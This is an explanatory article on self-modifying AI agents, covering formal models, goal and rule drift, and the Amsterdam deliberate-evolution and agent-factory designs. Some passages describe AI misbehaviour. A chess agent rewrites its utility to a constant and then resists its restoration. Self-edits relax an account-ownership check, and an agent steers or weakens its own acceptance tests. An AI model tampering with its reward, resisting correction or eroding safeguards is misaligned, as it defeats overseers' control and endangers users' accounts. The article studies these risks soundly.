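# Self-modifying agents: systems that rewrite their own decision rules, and whether their goals stay stable

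## What is a self-modifying agent, and what can it change?

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that can change the rules it uses to decide what to do. In artificial intelligence, the word "agent" covers any system that takes in observations and chooses actions towards some goal, from a chess program to a warehouse robot. Most agents keep the same rules until a programmer changes them, but a self-modifying agent can rewrite its own while it runs, whether they are source code, written instructions or stored numbers. Around 2000, Frances Brazier and Niek Wijngaards, with colleagues in Amsterdam, treated such a rewrite as a design task. Programmers now build agents that run on language models (the programs behind chatbots) and edit their own code. A rewrite can damage the rules as well as improve them, and after many rewrites the agent may pursue a goal that nobody chose.

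One example of a self-modifying agent is a program that looks up web pages to answer its owner's questions, such as when the last train leaves for Utrecht. The owner marks each answer right or wrong. The program stores notes, small scripts for reading timetables and price lists, rules ("open at most ten pages per question", "ask before using a password"), a line of code that computes its score, and an updater. The updater drafts a change to any of these, including itself, runs the old and new versions on twenty saved questions, and keeps whichever scores higher.

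*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines the basic terms mathematically. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which is whatever the agent then observes. The history is all the actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function from histories to actions, so it determines what the agent does next given everything that has happened. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent aims for a large discounted sum u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later steps count. In the look-up program, the rule sheet and the code that applies it belong to the policy. The utility is 1 after an answer that the owner marks right, and 0 otherwise.

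In the model, each action of a self-modifying agent is a pair (wₜ, πₜ₊₁), where wₜ acts on the world, for instance by opening a page, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose the next action. The agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current policy again. In a variant of the model, the pair is (wₜ, uₜ₊₁), and the agent chooses the utility function that guides its later decisions. Hibbard had used a similar device in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a policy function that returns both an action and the next policy function. He noted that in earlier models the agent can rewrite its program but cannot change the hardware that runs it.

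An agent cannot choose freely among all possible policies. A policy takes a history as input, and histories now contain policies, so the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose among names for policies, such as all finite computer programs, and accept that some policies have no name.

The successor is the agent that exists after a rewrite, whether the rewrite changed one line or replaced the whole program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the handover from an agent to a more intelligent successor "robust delegation". It treats the problem as the same whether an agent learns over time, makes a large improvement to itself or builds a powerful tool.

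### What the agent can change

The look-up program can change five things about itself, and they differ in how much of its later conduct hangs on them.

| Level, from shallow to deep | Where it sits in the look-up program | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | The notes file | Adds a note that the railway's site has a new address |
| Skills and tools | The folder of scripts | Writes a script that reads scanned timetables |
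| Policy | The rule sheet and the code that applies it | Raises the limit from ten pages to thirty |
| Goals | The line that computes the score | Gives the point for any answer that draws no complaint |
| The procedure that makes and accepts changes | The updater | Cuts the test from twenty saved questions to five |

A wrong note affects answers about one railway, a faulty script affects every scanned timetable, and a bad rule affects every question. A new score changes which answers count as good. Changing the updater has the widest effect because every later change passes through it. A test of only five questions is more likely to let through a poor script or even a rewritten score.

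*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) sets out a similar ladder for agents built on language models. It rates changing a single answer as low risk and changing the improvement procedure as the highest risk. These ratings are judgements, because the paper proposes a design without implementing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies changes by how long they last. Choosing a different skill from the library affects one session, a newly written skill or an edited prompt persists, and retraining the model counts as permanent.

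How deep a change is doesn't always match how dangerous it is, though, because material can move from one level to the next. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how an observation can turn into evidence, then into an instruction, and finally into authority to use a tool. Suppose the look-up program notes that its owner once let it use a saved password on the railway's site. The note is true and harmless. But if a later edit shortens it to the rule "use saved passwords on travel sites", a one-time permission for one site becomes a standing permission for all travel sites.

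These levels are harder to find in an agent built on a language model. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and on the text and code around the model. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides the agent into a frozen language model and the parts that can be edited: prompts, tools, sub-agents and the code that coordinates them. A new prompt can change the policy without changing any weights. Such an agent often has no code that computes a score. Its goal lies in the wording of the prompt and the tendencies that training left in the weights, so a change of goal is easy to miss.

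A change of goals can also be abrupt. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command instead of a move, and the command sets its utility function to the constant 1. Every game then gets a perfect score, and the agent has nothing left to do except stop anyone from restoring the old function.

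The updater, too, has separable parts. Chen and colleagues distinguish proposing candidate changes, selecting one or none, and a commit step that can also quarantine a change. Selection uses an estimate of the change's usefulness and evidence that it is permitted. An agent could steer its own future without changing its tests by proposing only one kind of edit. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) also lists the layer that accepts edits separately from the agent's learning algorithm, and adds another changeable part, the range of hypotheses the agent can represent.

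In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) instead places the criterion by which a system judges its revisions at the deepest level, with the procedure that carries them out one level above. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current artificial system that revises its own criterion. The order is open to argument because two parts of the look-up program fit Koch's description of the criterion: the score, which defines the program's purpose, and the test on saved questions, which determines which edits are kept.

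### How self-modification differs from learning

Ordinary learning also changes what a program does, and researchers disagree about where it ends and self-modification begins. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, learning need not involve any self-modification. A policy maps the whole history to an action, so a program that answers better in its hundredth week than in its first may have followed the same policy throughout, one that already contained the instructions for learning. They count Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates how good each action is in each situation and revises the estimates after every trial, as learning without self-modification. By the same reasoning, the look-up program does not modify its policy when it saves a note, but it does when it replaces the code that turns notes and questions into actions.

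Surveys of language-model agents use a different definition. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-evolving" for an agent that changes its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience in order to perform better later. The change must last and affect the policy, and the agent must have some way to explore or to start learning on its own. A saved note that affects later look-ups can meet this definition, but an instruction that the program follows once and does not keep cannot.

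Gao and colleagues distinguish self-modifying agents from two related fields, lifelong learning and model editing. Lifelong learning trains a model on a series of tasks without losing what it already knew, but someone else usually supplies the tasks, and the stored examples are used mainly to adjust the weights. Model editing corrects a particular fact inside a model using a method its designer chose in advance. Chen and colleagues instead describe three levels of agent: a stateful agent retains information, an adaptive agent updates it from experience, and a self-evolving agent makes those updates within its own running loop. They mostly leave out the training of static models.

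Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "policy". A saved note doesn't change the policy in the narrower sense, the complete map from histories to actions, but it can considerably change the policy in the wider sense, how the program will behave from now on. The narrower sense suits proofs. The wider one is safer for questions about drift, because a harmful change in behaviour is harmful whichever definition is used.

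The wider usage can be too broad, however. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes feedback through a shared memory as "implicit self-modification", although no weights change and the agents have no explicit means of editing themselves. By that definition, nearly every agent with a memory modifies itself, so the term no longer distinguishes between kinds of agent. A more workable definition is a change that an agent makes, or brings about, to its own decision rules, goals or structure. The plain note is a borderline case.

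Researchers also disagree about whether a human may veto the agent's changes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) requires a degree of autonomy that rules out any human veto within the loop, so the look-up program would not qualify if its owner insisted on approving edits. Gao and colleagues don't require this, since they regard full autonomy as an aspiration, and they concede that researchers are still negotiating the boundaries of the field. Their choice seems better for studying drift, because an edit changes the rule in the same way whether or not the owner has a veto. The veto affects only the chance that somebody stops the edit.

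### Who makes the change

In the simplest case, the agent does all the work itself, as the look-up program does with its own updater. Stroganov (2026) builds such an agent in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* from a language model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The model reads its current prompt, drafts a new one, tests it in conversations, and then either commits it or declares that no further change would help. If it commits the draft, it also writes a handover message to its successor.

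The look-up program could instead send a description of its parts to an outside service and receive a rebuilt version of itself in return. The Amsterdam researchers call such a service an agent factory. The program requests the change, but the service carries it out.

Evolutionary search doesn't even need the request. A search program keeps a population of variants, alters some of them, scores them all and builds the next round from the best, so no single variant has to decide anything about its own future. Gao and colleagues give the example of Promptbreeder, which maintains a population of prompts to find more effective ones.

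Training involves the agent even less. A developer runs an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce some measure of error, and the model takes no part in arranging this. Koch concludes that a model altered only by an external trainer does not modify itself. If the system is defined to include both the model and the trainer, the combined system may modify itself. Koch asks people who discuss self-modification to state where they draw the boundary, and warns that widening it changes which system is being described without making the model inside it a self-modifier. By the same argument, the factory rebuilds the look-up program from outside, while the program and factory together are a system that modifies itself.

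The boundary matters for drift because each of these systems uses its own standard of improvement. The look-up program's updater uses twenty saved questions, the factory uses the description it received, a search uses its scoring rule, and an optimiser uses its measure of error. If the standard in use omits something the owner cares about, it does not protect that thing.

A change also doesn't have to be deliberate. Everitt and colleagues include among their examples of self-modification a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, because the collision alters the rover's future policy. Koch treats whether a change is deliberate as separate from how deep it is, since a deep change can be blind, and a system can have a detailed picture of itself that plays no part in how it changes.

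### Value drift and rule drift

An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes *value drift* as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often unintentionally. In a self-modifying agent, value drift means that the agent's goals move away from its original ones over one or more rewrites.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, discuss a form of it called intrinsification, in which an agent adopts a means to its goal as a permanent goal. They test for early signs in a simulated investment fund. The agent's assigned goal is, for instance, to reduce the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but its instructions are to pursue profit until the fund reaches a set size and then return to reducing emissions. If it keeps buying for profit after that point, the means has replaced the goal. This agent does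 not edit itself, but the same thing would happen in the look-up program if it began to favour quick replies because they let it answer more questions, and a later edit then added speed to the score.

A commenter on *value drift threat models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that a lasting change in the agent's surroundings can also be enough to cause value drift. The agent then has to apply its old values to situations unlike any in which it acquired them.

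Rule drift occurs when an agent's decision rules move away from those its designers approved, even if its stated goals stay the same. Liu and Long (2026) describe a case in *Masked Erosion*. Their assistant carries out tasks in apps for a user, and its notes hold login details, some of which belong to other people. One of its written safeguards is to check, after logging in, whose account it has entered. A language model then rewrites the instructions so that they take less work to follow, and each edit is kept or discarded based on a trial on a batch of tasks. Some of the edits that are kept relax the account check, even though the assistant's task has not changed.

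An agent can even break a rule to uphold a value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes coding agents that abandon a written constraint when it conflicts with security or privacy. Someone who saw only the broken constraint might mistakenly conclude that the agents had lost their values.

An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent's decision rule or its goal has changed. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, every policy is optimal under some utility function, such as one that gives full utility whenever the latest action matches the policy. Any new habit of the look-up program could therefore be explained by a changed rule or a changed goal. To tell them apart, an observer needs further evidence, such as the stated goal or the line of code that computes the score.

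### Three questions about stability

An agent "wants" to keep its goals, in the narrow sense used here, if its own calculation ranks the available rewrites that keep its present utility function above those that replace it. Everitt and colleagues ask whether this is true of agents that can make almost any change to themselves at any moment, an assumption that overstates what a real agent could do.

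*Embedded Agency* asks how an agent that keeps finding new ways to improve itself could be sure that it won't change its original goals in undesirable ways. One difficulty is that the successor may be far more capable than the agent that has to judge it. Koch identifies another. Every judgement needs a standard that stays fixed while the judgement is made, and if the agent can edit that standard too, something else has to judge the edit.

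Finding out whether the goals survive requires observing the agent over many rewrites. Stroganov tests experimentally whether a model's values stay consistent or degrade as it revises its own prompt. The experiments measure what is written in the prompts, which may differ from what the model does.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The look-up program may rank its present score above every alternative and still install an edit that changes it, because none of the twenty saved questions revealed the change. It may have an excellent test but no reason to use it, if its own calculation favours a new score. Or it may lack both the preference and the test, yet keep its goal for years because no edit happened to alter the line that defines it.

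## How can an agent work out a redesign of itself or another agent?

An agent redesigning itself or another agent usually starts from something the result should be able to do, such as finding scientific papers on request. But it can change only the agent's structure, which consists of components, the connections between them and the rules inside them, so it has to work out which structure would provide the desired ability. Between 1998 and 2000, Frances Brazier, Catholijn Jonker, Jan Treur and Niek Wijngaards, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, described an agent that works this out by reasoning, and they built a prototype that could add a new agent to a running system.

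### Deliberate evolution

Most earlier work on creating agents while a system runs used genetic programming, which searches for programs by evolving them. Brazier, Jonker and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberate Evolution in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that although an agent may act independently during its own lifetime, it is passive over several generations because it has no influence on what later agents will be like.

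In their alternative, an agent reasons about what kind of agent the system needs before creating it, so they called the process deliberate evolution. They compare it to genetic engineering, with the properties wanted in the new agent corresponding to an organism's traits and the agent's structure to its DNA. An agent that knows which software components produce a property can choose those components, much as a geneticist can choose genes known to produce a trait. Artificial agents also let researchers study this process without the ethical problems of redesigning living things.

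Brazier, Jonker and colleagues had already proposed this approach for electronic commerce in a 1998 report, also called *Deliberate evolution in multi-agent systems*. In the 2000 paper's examples, a broker agent, which connects clients with services, could create a personal assistant for each new client and modify it when the client's requirements changed. The broker could also add a second broker when its own workload became too heavy.

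To design a program deliberately, an agent needs explicit knowledge of which structures produce which properties. Someone has to write that knowledge down first, and the agent cannot arrive at a design that the knowledge does not cover. Genetic programming does not require this knowledge, since the developer needs only a way to vary programs and a way to score them.

The agent first adopts the goal, possibly from another agent, that an agent with certain properties should exist. It refines those properties until they are specific enough to guide a design, works out a structure that would have them, and forms the intention to create an agent with that structure. It acts on the world only after these steps. Brazier and colleagues call this a "mind-matter approach" because the agent reasons about a description of the system and then changes the material system that the description represents.

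An agent can redesign a system only if it can read a description of that system. The group built its systems in DESIRE ("DEsign and Specification of Interacting REasoning components"), a modelling framework. As Brazier, van Langen and Treur explain in *Strategic Knowledge in Compositional Design Models* (1998), a DESIRE model consists of components, which can contain smaller components. Information links carry the output of one component to the input of another, and task control knowledge determines when each component becomes active. The software generates executable code from the detailed design, so an agent can reason about named parts and their connections instead of editing code.

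### The generic agent model

The design agent starts from a generic agent model, a general plan that the group had already used for several kinds of agent, including negotiating agents, brokers and simulations of animal behaviour. The model has six components. The right-hand column below illustrates them with a personal assistant that answers a client's questions.

| Component | What it does | Example |
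|---|---|---|
| Own Process Control | Reasons about the agent's own goals, plans and processes | Puts an urgent question ahead of a routine one |
| Agent Interaction Management | Communicates with other agents | Receives the client's question |
| Maintenance of Agent Information | Stores what the agent knows about other agents | Notes which agent can search for papers |
| World Interaction Management | Observes the external world and acts on it | Opens a web page |
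| Maintenance of World Information | Stores what the agent knows about the world | Notes what the page contained |
| Agent Specific Task | Does the work particular to this agent | Designs a helper agent |

The first five components give the agent what Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called weak agency in 1995, meaning that it acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, reacts to events and takes the initiative. The sixth component, Agent Specific Task, differs from one agent to the next. To build an agent that designs agents, the group put a complete model of the design process in this component.

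This design process can receive a request for a new ability through the Agent Interaction Management component. The World Interaction Management component observes the running system's structure, passes what it finds to the design process, and issues the action that puts the finished design into effect.

The agent works from a description of the whole multi-agent system, including itself, so the model does not limit it to redesigning other agents. In the published example, though, the main change is the addition of a new agent.

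### The generic design model

The design process works on both a set of requirements and a design object description. The requirements are statements of properties that the designed object must or should have, and the description is a formal account of the object's structure. Both can change before the process ends, and a separate part of the model selects which to work on next.

*Redesign and reuse in compositional knowledge-based systems* (Brazier, van Langen and colleagues, 1996) divides this part, co-ordination of the design process, into two sub-processes. The first evaluates how the design is going and decides whether to continue with the requirements, continue with the description, or stop. The second keeps track of the requirements that the description currently has to meet.

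Co-ordination can also involve choosing an overall strategy. Brazier, van Langen and Treur illustrate this with the design of a house, where the strategy depends on the time left. If more than 100 hours remain, the rules select an explorative strategy, which starts a design from scratch. Otherwise, they select a practical one, which tries to reuse an existing design. A project that has used 20 of its 200 hours therefore gets the explorative strategy. If its limit were 100 hours, it would get the practical one.

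Manipulation of requirements has four sub-processes:

- Modification analyses the current set of requirements, generates possible changes, compares them and selects the most promising.
- Deductive refinement derives more specific requirements that follow logically from those already in the set.
- Maintenance of the current set stores it and keeps it up to date.
- Maintenance of the history records earlier sets and how they changed.

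Manipulation of design object descriptions has the same four sub-processes, applied to structure. Here, modification compares the current description with the current requirements to find what is missing. Deductive refinement derives what else must be true of the structure from the current description.

Besides providing a record, the history lets the process recognise when it has returned to an earlier state and try another direction. Otherwise, it could repeat the same choices forever. In the 1996 paper's example, a design takes nine steps, five changing the requirements and four changing the description. After the eighth step, the design has the same combination of requirements and description as it had after the second.

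Brazier and colleagues define a design solution as a set of requirements together with a description that satisfies them "according to given domain knowledge". The process can therefore succeed by improving the design or by changing the requirements. In ordinary design, changing the requirements is often reasonable, because clients' initial requirements tend to be vague, incomplete or contradictory. It is riskier when an agent redesigns itself, because the agent also uses the requirements to decide whether to accept the result.

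The model partly deals with this by having the process hold the current requirements fixed while it works on the description and judges the description against them. This gives each judgement the fixed standard that Koch says it needs. But the standard can still change between judgements, and nothing in the model itself protects any requirement from later change.

### Hard and preferred requirements

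Each requirement comes with a qualification, a statement of how much it matters. A hard requirement must hold in the finished design, but not necessarily at every stage before that. For example, an architect can deal with the customer's wishes first and building regulations later, as long as the final design complies with both. A soft requirement is desirable but not essential. Qualifications can also rank one requirement above another.

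In the house example, the client's hard requirements are a volume between 255 and 265 cubic metres and outer walls that are not synthetic. The client also has a soft preference for the front door to face west, towards the road, so that guests can reach it easily. The architect has a soft preference for it to face south, because the wind usually comes from the west and the architect ranks protection from the weather above easy access.

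Under the explorative strategy, the architect raises the conflict with the client, and they agree that the door should face south. Under the practical strategy, a rule removes all of the client's soft requirements but keeps the architect's. Both strategies drop the client's original requirement for the door, but the architect consults the client only under the first. A self-redesigning agent with a similar rule could discard a user's preferences only because it was short of time.

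A redesign process can set a soft requirement aside and return to it later. The 1996 paper follows the redesign of a program that diagnoses faults by proposing hypotheses and testing them. An engineer adds a hard requirement, that the program propose fewer faulty hypotheses than it would by choosing at random, and a soft one, that it be able to determine a strategy for proposing hypotheses. The process sets the soft requirement aside until it has satisfied the hard ones, then retrieves it from the history and changes the design again to satisfy it. It can do this because the history stores both the requirement and the reason it was removed, which was its lower qualification.

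### The information gatherer

Brazier, Jonker and colleagues (1998), in *The Role of Abilities of Agents in Re-design*, published a trace of a prototype refining requirements for a new agent. The existing system contains agents A, B and C and a material world W. Agent A has a connection to C and to the world, while B has a connection only to C. The system lacks an agent that can gather information for A, and two requirements describe the missing agent, which the trace calls D:

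- r_m1: agent D solves part of a problem for agent A by acting as its information gatherer. It receives A's queries, observes the world and returns answers.
- r_m2: the task of agent D is to search the internet for scientific publications.

The trace treats all requirements as equally important, so it doesn't distinguish hard requirements from soft ones. The prototype first checks the two requirements for conflicts and finds none. It also finds that r_m2 concerns only domain knowledge, meaning what D should search for, whereas r_m1 concerns tasks, meaning what D must be able to do. It therefore restricts the working set to requirements about tasks, deleting r_m2 and leaving only r_m1. The plan is to restore r_m2 once the design meets all the task requirements.

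This order makes sense, because an agent needs a way to search before it can have a subject to search for. But the final result then depends on the process restoring r_m2 later. If it never did, it could produce a working information gatherer that had no instruction to look for scientific papers but still satisfied every requirement left in the set.

The prototype next examines r_m1. It finds that the requirement is about the multi-agent system as a whole and has not yet been refined. No single component can make a system "solve a subproblem", so the prototype replaces the general demand with demands on individual agents and on the world. It adds four requirements, r_e1 to r_e4, and records that together they refine r_m1. It then turns to r_e1 and refines it into r_s1 and r_s2. The result so far is a tree:

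- r_m1: D gathers information for A.
  - r_e1: A can communicate with D in both directions.
    - r_s1: A can receive communication from D.
    - r_s2: A can send communication to D.
  - r_e2: D can communicate with A in both directions.
  - r_e3: D can actively observe world W.
  - r_e4: W can process D's active observations.

The last of the four is a requirement on the world, because an observation needs something to respond to it. In a software system, D could send a valid search request and receive nothing if no part of the environment handled such requests. In this framework, the world has properties rather than abilities because it is not an agent.

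The first of the four applies to agent A, even though the purpose of the redesign was to add agent D. If A could not already exchange messages with D, the redesign would have to give it a way to do so. In the 2000 paper, A also works out the design, so adding a helper can involve slightly modifying the designer.

The prototype refines abilities in two ways. Specialisation divides an ability into narrower ones, as when two-way communication becomes sending and receiving. Realisation divides an ability into reasoning about an activity and carrying it out. Applying both to two-way communication yields four abilities: reasoning about sending, sending, reasoning about receiving, and receiving. Some abilities depend on others. For instance, an agent can co-operate only if it can communicate in both directions and control its own processes.

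These refinement rules affect which agents meet the requirements. In the 1998 trace, two-way communication becomes two requirements, r_s1 and r_s2. The rule in the 2000 paper adds a third, that the agent must be able to combine receiving with sending. An agent that could do each separately but could not connect an incoming question to an outgoing answer would meet the 1998 requirements but not all of those in the 2000 paper. The later rule also copies the original requirement's qualification to each new one, so refining a hard requirement this way cannot make it soft.

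### Choosing a structure

The trace ends with the refined requirements, and the 2000 paper explains how the agent turns them into a structure. The agent keeps refining until each requirement corresponds almost directly to something it can build. For example, it expands the requirement that agent D be capable of active observation into a hierarchy of ten statements. D must be able to start observations and process their results, to reason about and carry out each of these tasks, and to combine the parts.

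The agent then turns a refined requirement into assessment points, which are small properties that it can check for in the current description. If a property is missing, the agent adds a building block associated with it. The agent repeats this until the description meets the requirements.

The description is a list of formal statements about components and links. In the paper's example, component `c_00` is the multi-agent system, `c_01` is agent A and `c_04` is the world. The link `lm_01` carries active observations from agent A to the world. The numbered identifiers let two parts of a system have the same name without confusion. The new design, `dod_55`, adds a component `c_05`, identifies it as agent D, and makes it part of `c_00`.

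The redesign of the diagnostic program in the 1996 paper is a more complete example of choosing a structure. The original requirement, to produce fewer faulty hypotheses than random choice, is too abstract to implement directly. By default, the redesign process interprets it to mean that the program must determine hypotheses in a structured way. From this it deduces that the program must be able to generate, compare and select hypotheses. It then replaces the old component for determining hypotheses with one from a library, which has a subcomponent for each of these three abilities. The history records which requirement each subcomponent is meant to satisfy. A human engineer supplies the specialised knowledge that the general-purpose components lack.

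The default interpretation is the weak point. Although the last part of the reasoning is deductive, no deduction guarantees that a program with those three abilities will propose fewer faulty hypotheses. If its comparison component ranked hypotheses badly, it could even do worse than chance. The published process finds the required components in the description and marks all requirements as satisfied, without running the program to count its mistakes. Brazier and colleagues recognise the need for further research on how redesign systems can take a structure's behaviour into account.

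When an agent accepts a redesign, it knows only that the new structure meets the requirements according to its own rules for connecting structure to behaviour. If one of those rules is wrong, the same mistake affects both the choice of components and the check that approves them.

### Changing the system while it runs

So far the agent has changed only a description. To change the system itself, agent A issues the action `modify_according_to(dod_55)`, which sends the planned changes to the external world. Besides websites and physical surroundings, the external world here includes the material form of the agents themselves, which is the executable specification from which they run.

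The external world must be able to receive an action that modifies the system, along with the information it contains, and carry it out. It interrupts the parts that the modification affects, while the rest of the system can keep running. It stores the information state of each interrupted part, meaning the information that part currently holds and what it is working on. It then alters the executable specification of those parts and restarts them with the correct states.

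Storing the states matters because an agent may be partway through a task when it is changed. Suppose a client has just asked agent A a question, and A is changed so that it can pass the question to D. If A restarted with an empty memory, it would be connected to D but would have lost the question. Keeping the state is harder when a component's structure changes so much that its old information no longer fits. The paper requires the correct states but gives no procedure for converting the old information to the new form.

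In the example, agent D begins work as an ordinary member of the system. Agent A asks D to find out more about a subject. D observes the world, interprets the results and reports back, and A can then answer its client.

Leaving the alteration to the external world also helps when an agent redesigns itself, which Brazier and Wijngaards considered in *Designing Self-Modifying Agents* (2001). An interrupted agent cannot restart itself, so something outside it has to finish the job. With an agent factory, a dedicated service does this. The agent then no longer controls the result once it has issued the action, and whether the successor matches the design depends on how faithfully the outside mechanism carries out that action.

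### What the prototype demonstrated

The group implemented a design agent that redesigned its own multi-agent system and put the result into effect. This showed that formal requirements, a readable description of the system, knowledge connecting the two, and an update at run time could work together. *Compositional Design of a Generic Design Agent* also describes a prototype for automated agent design, within an architecture meant for use on the internet.

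The prototype is weaker evidence about redesign in general. Brazier and colleagues describe its design process as "fairly linear", because it generated and selected few options. The model allows for comparing several proposals and choosing the most promising, but the prototype barely tested this step. It also relied heavily on its supplied list of requirements, its generic models and its library of building blocks. Brazier and colleagues mention that designers could extend the model with explicit strategic knowledge for generating options, of the kind used in the house example.

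The 2000 paper reports no measurements of how often the designs worked and no comparison with genetic programming. Use in electronic commerce, where frequent changes in clients and workload would have forced the system to redesign itself repeatedly, was still only planned. The worked example contains one redesign, so it provides no evidence about whether requirements would survive a long series of them.

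## What does an agent factory do, and what could drift when it rebuilds an agent?

Brazier and Wijngaards published *Designing Self-Modifying Agents* in 2001 as a chapter in *Computational and Cognitive Models of Creative Design V*. In companion papers, the same group explains how an agent factory rebuilds an agent from outside. One of these, *Automated servicing of agents* (Brazier and Wijngaards, 2001), proposes a separate facility that automatically modifies agents so they can keep up with changes in their environment.

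In *Structuring Agents for Adaptation*, van Splunter, Wijngaards and Brazier use "adaptation" only for structural changes to an agent, including changes to what it knows. An agent that merely swaps one plan for another has not adapted. The agent factory's main purpose is to change an agent's functionality, meaning what it is able to do, and they found little research on this. Such a change might add a new language for communicating with other agents or a new protocol for auctions. An agent may notice that it lacks an ability and still be unable to add it.

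### Blueprints, components and slots

The factory depends on three assumptions:

- Agents consist of parts that a designer can reuse.
- Each agent has two descriptions, a conceptual one and an operational one.
- The reusable parts can carry annotations, which are labels stating what a part does and what it assumes, and the factory has knowledge about these annotations.

The factory takes the agent's blueprint, which describes the agent's parts and how they fit together, and produces a modified one. It does this redesign using the generic design model, for which the group cites *Automated (Re-)Design of Software Agents* (Brazier and Wijngaards, 2002).

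A blueprint contains components, which perform tasks, and data types, which describe the information that passes between them. Components can have slots for other components. Each slot specifies what the component placed there should do and what inputs and outputs it must have. Van Splunter and colleagues call components with slots "grey boxes", because the factory can see and change what is in the slots but not everything else inside. A component with no slots would be a black box, which the factory could only keep or replace.

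Their example is an agent that judges a website's relevance to a search term by counting how often the term occurs on its pages. The agent's overall structure is the generic agent model, here with seven slots because managing co-operation has its own slot. The slot for the agent's specific task contains a component called `web-page-analysis`, which has one slot for selecting pages and another for analysing them.

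The conceptual description gives the purpose of each part, and the operational description gives the software that carries it out. For example, the page analysis slot contains `page-ranking-by-search-term` in the conceptual description, and two operational components do this job. The first, `two-set-enumerator`, goes through the combinations of pages and terms, judging by its name. The second, `count-substring-in-string`, counts how often a short piece of text occurs in a longer one.

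Separating the levels is useful when an agent moves to a different computer system. The factory can keep the conceptual description and rebuild the agent with other operational components, even in a different code base. The group calls this generative migration. The factory may therefore rebuild an agent when nobody wants its behaviour to change.

Because a list of parts doesn't show what happens when, the factory also uses co-ordination patterns. A co-ordination pattern specifies the order of the tasks that a group of components has to perform. The web-page analyser has this one:

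1. Collect jobs in a job list.
2. Select a job.
3. Perform the selected job.
4. Remove it from the list.
5. Return to the first step.

The factory uses the pattern to check that the components together can produce the required behaviour. One task may need several components. Collecting jobs, for instance, needs one component to receive requests and another to store them, so a more detailed pattern divides the task into obtaining an item and adding it to the list. Van Splunter and colleagues explain how tasks correspond to components, but they report no trial of the finished analyser on real pages. The factory can use such a pattern to detect that no component stores the requests, but not that the analyser ranks pages badly.

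### Rebuilding the web-page analyser

In the published example, the owner of the analyser is a preferred client of some websites and wants a higher quality of service for those sites than for the rest. She has five new requirements:

- The agent has two levels of quality for assessing relevance.
- It uses other methods besides a single search term, and analysis with synonyms counts as the better quality.
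- It keeps a list of the sites where its client is a preferred client.
- It receives information about each site's preferred clients.
- A co-ordination pattern connects each request to a quality of service.

A library of components contains an alternative to `web-page-analysis` with an extra slot for expanding the search term. A component that looks up synonyms in a database fits this slot. The alternative also has a setting for how far to expand the term. At zero, it searches for the original term alone, so it can provide both levels of quality. Another new component decides which level applies to each request.

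| Part of the task | Before the rebuild | After the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the quality of service | None | `method-determination` |
| Main analysis component | `web-page-analysis` | `extended-web-page-analysis` |
| Selecting pages | `pages-to-be-analysed-determination` | Unchanged |
| Expanding the search term | None | `synonym-determination` |
| Ranking pages | `page-ranking-by-search-term` | `page-ranking-by-multiple-search-terms` |

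The two levels can give different answers. Suppose one page contains "train" six times and "railway" once, and another contains "train" twice and "railway" nine times. For the search term "train", the standard analysis ranks the first page higher, six to two. If the better analysis adds the counts for both words, it ranks the second page higher, eleven to seven.

The co-ordination pattern changes too. To perform a job, the agent now prepares for it, plans the work, carries out the plan and finishes. Planning is the main addition, because that is when the agent chooses the quality of service.

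The published design covers only the agent's specific task, so it doesn't show where the analyser keeps its list of sites or how it receives information about preferred clients. According to the text, the analysis component's slots can be filled with parts from the old version and only the synonym component has to be found, but the diagram also shows a different ranking component. That change makes sense because the analyser now has several terms to count, but it shows that a rebuild can alter more than its description mentions, even in a small example.

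*Structuring Agents for Adaptation* describes the redesign process as completely automated. A later, more cautious assessment by van Splunter, Wijngaards, Brazier and Debbie Richards, written for AISB's *Fourth Symposium on Adaptive Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), compares the Dutch factory with Irish and Italian projects of the same name. The Italian factory produced a skeleton of code for a programmer to complete, and the Irish one left most design choices to a person. Only the Dutch factory could automatically adapt an agent it had built earlier. But it could not yet retrieve components automatically, so a person may have had to find the extended analysis component in the library. All three factories had few annotated components and few users.

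### Changing itself or being serviced from outside

In deliberate evolution, as Brazier and colleagues described it in 2000, an agent works out its new design itself. With a factory, the agent at most notices that it needs to change, and its owner or another agent may notice this instead. Van Splunter and colleagues consider it irrelevant to their paper who notices the need. They are right about the construction process, since the factory can handle the same request in the same way whoever sends it.

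Who reports the need matters for drift, because the reporter influences the requirements. The owner of the web-page analyser asked for better results on certain sites. If the analyser reported its own needs, it might record that its queue of requests was growing and ask for faster analysis. The factory could then replace a thorough component with a quick one. The agent would have changed its own future behaviour without editing any code, and every step in the factory would have worked as intended.

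Servicing from outside has an important advantage. The factory can keep its library, annotations and checks where the agent cannot edit them, so a faulty agent cannot weaken the standard its successor has to meet. An agent that contains its own design process has no such separation unless someone adds it. But a factory may serve many agents from the same library, so one wrong annotation could affect all of them.

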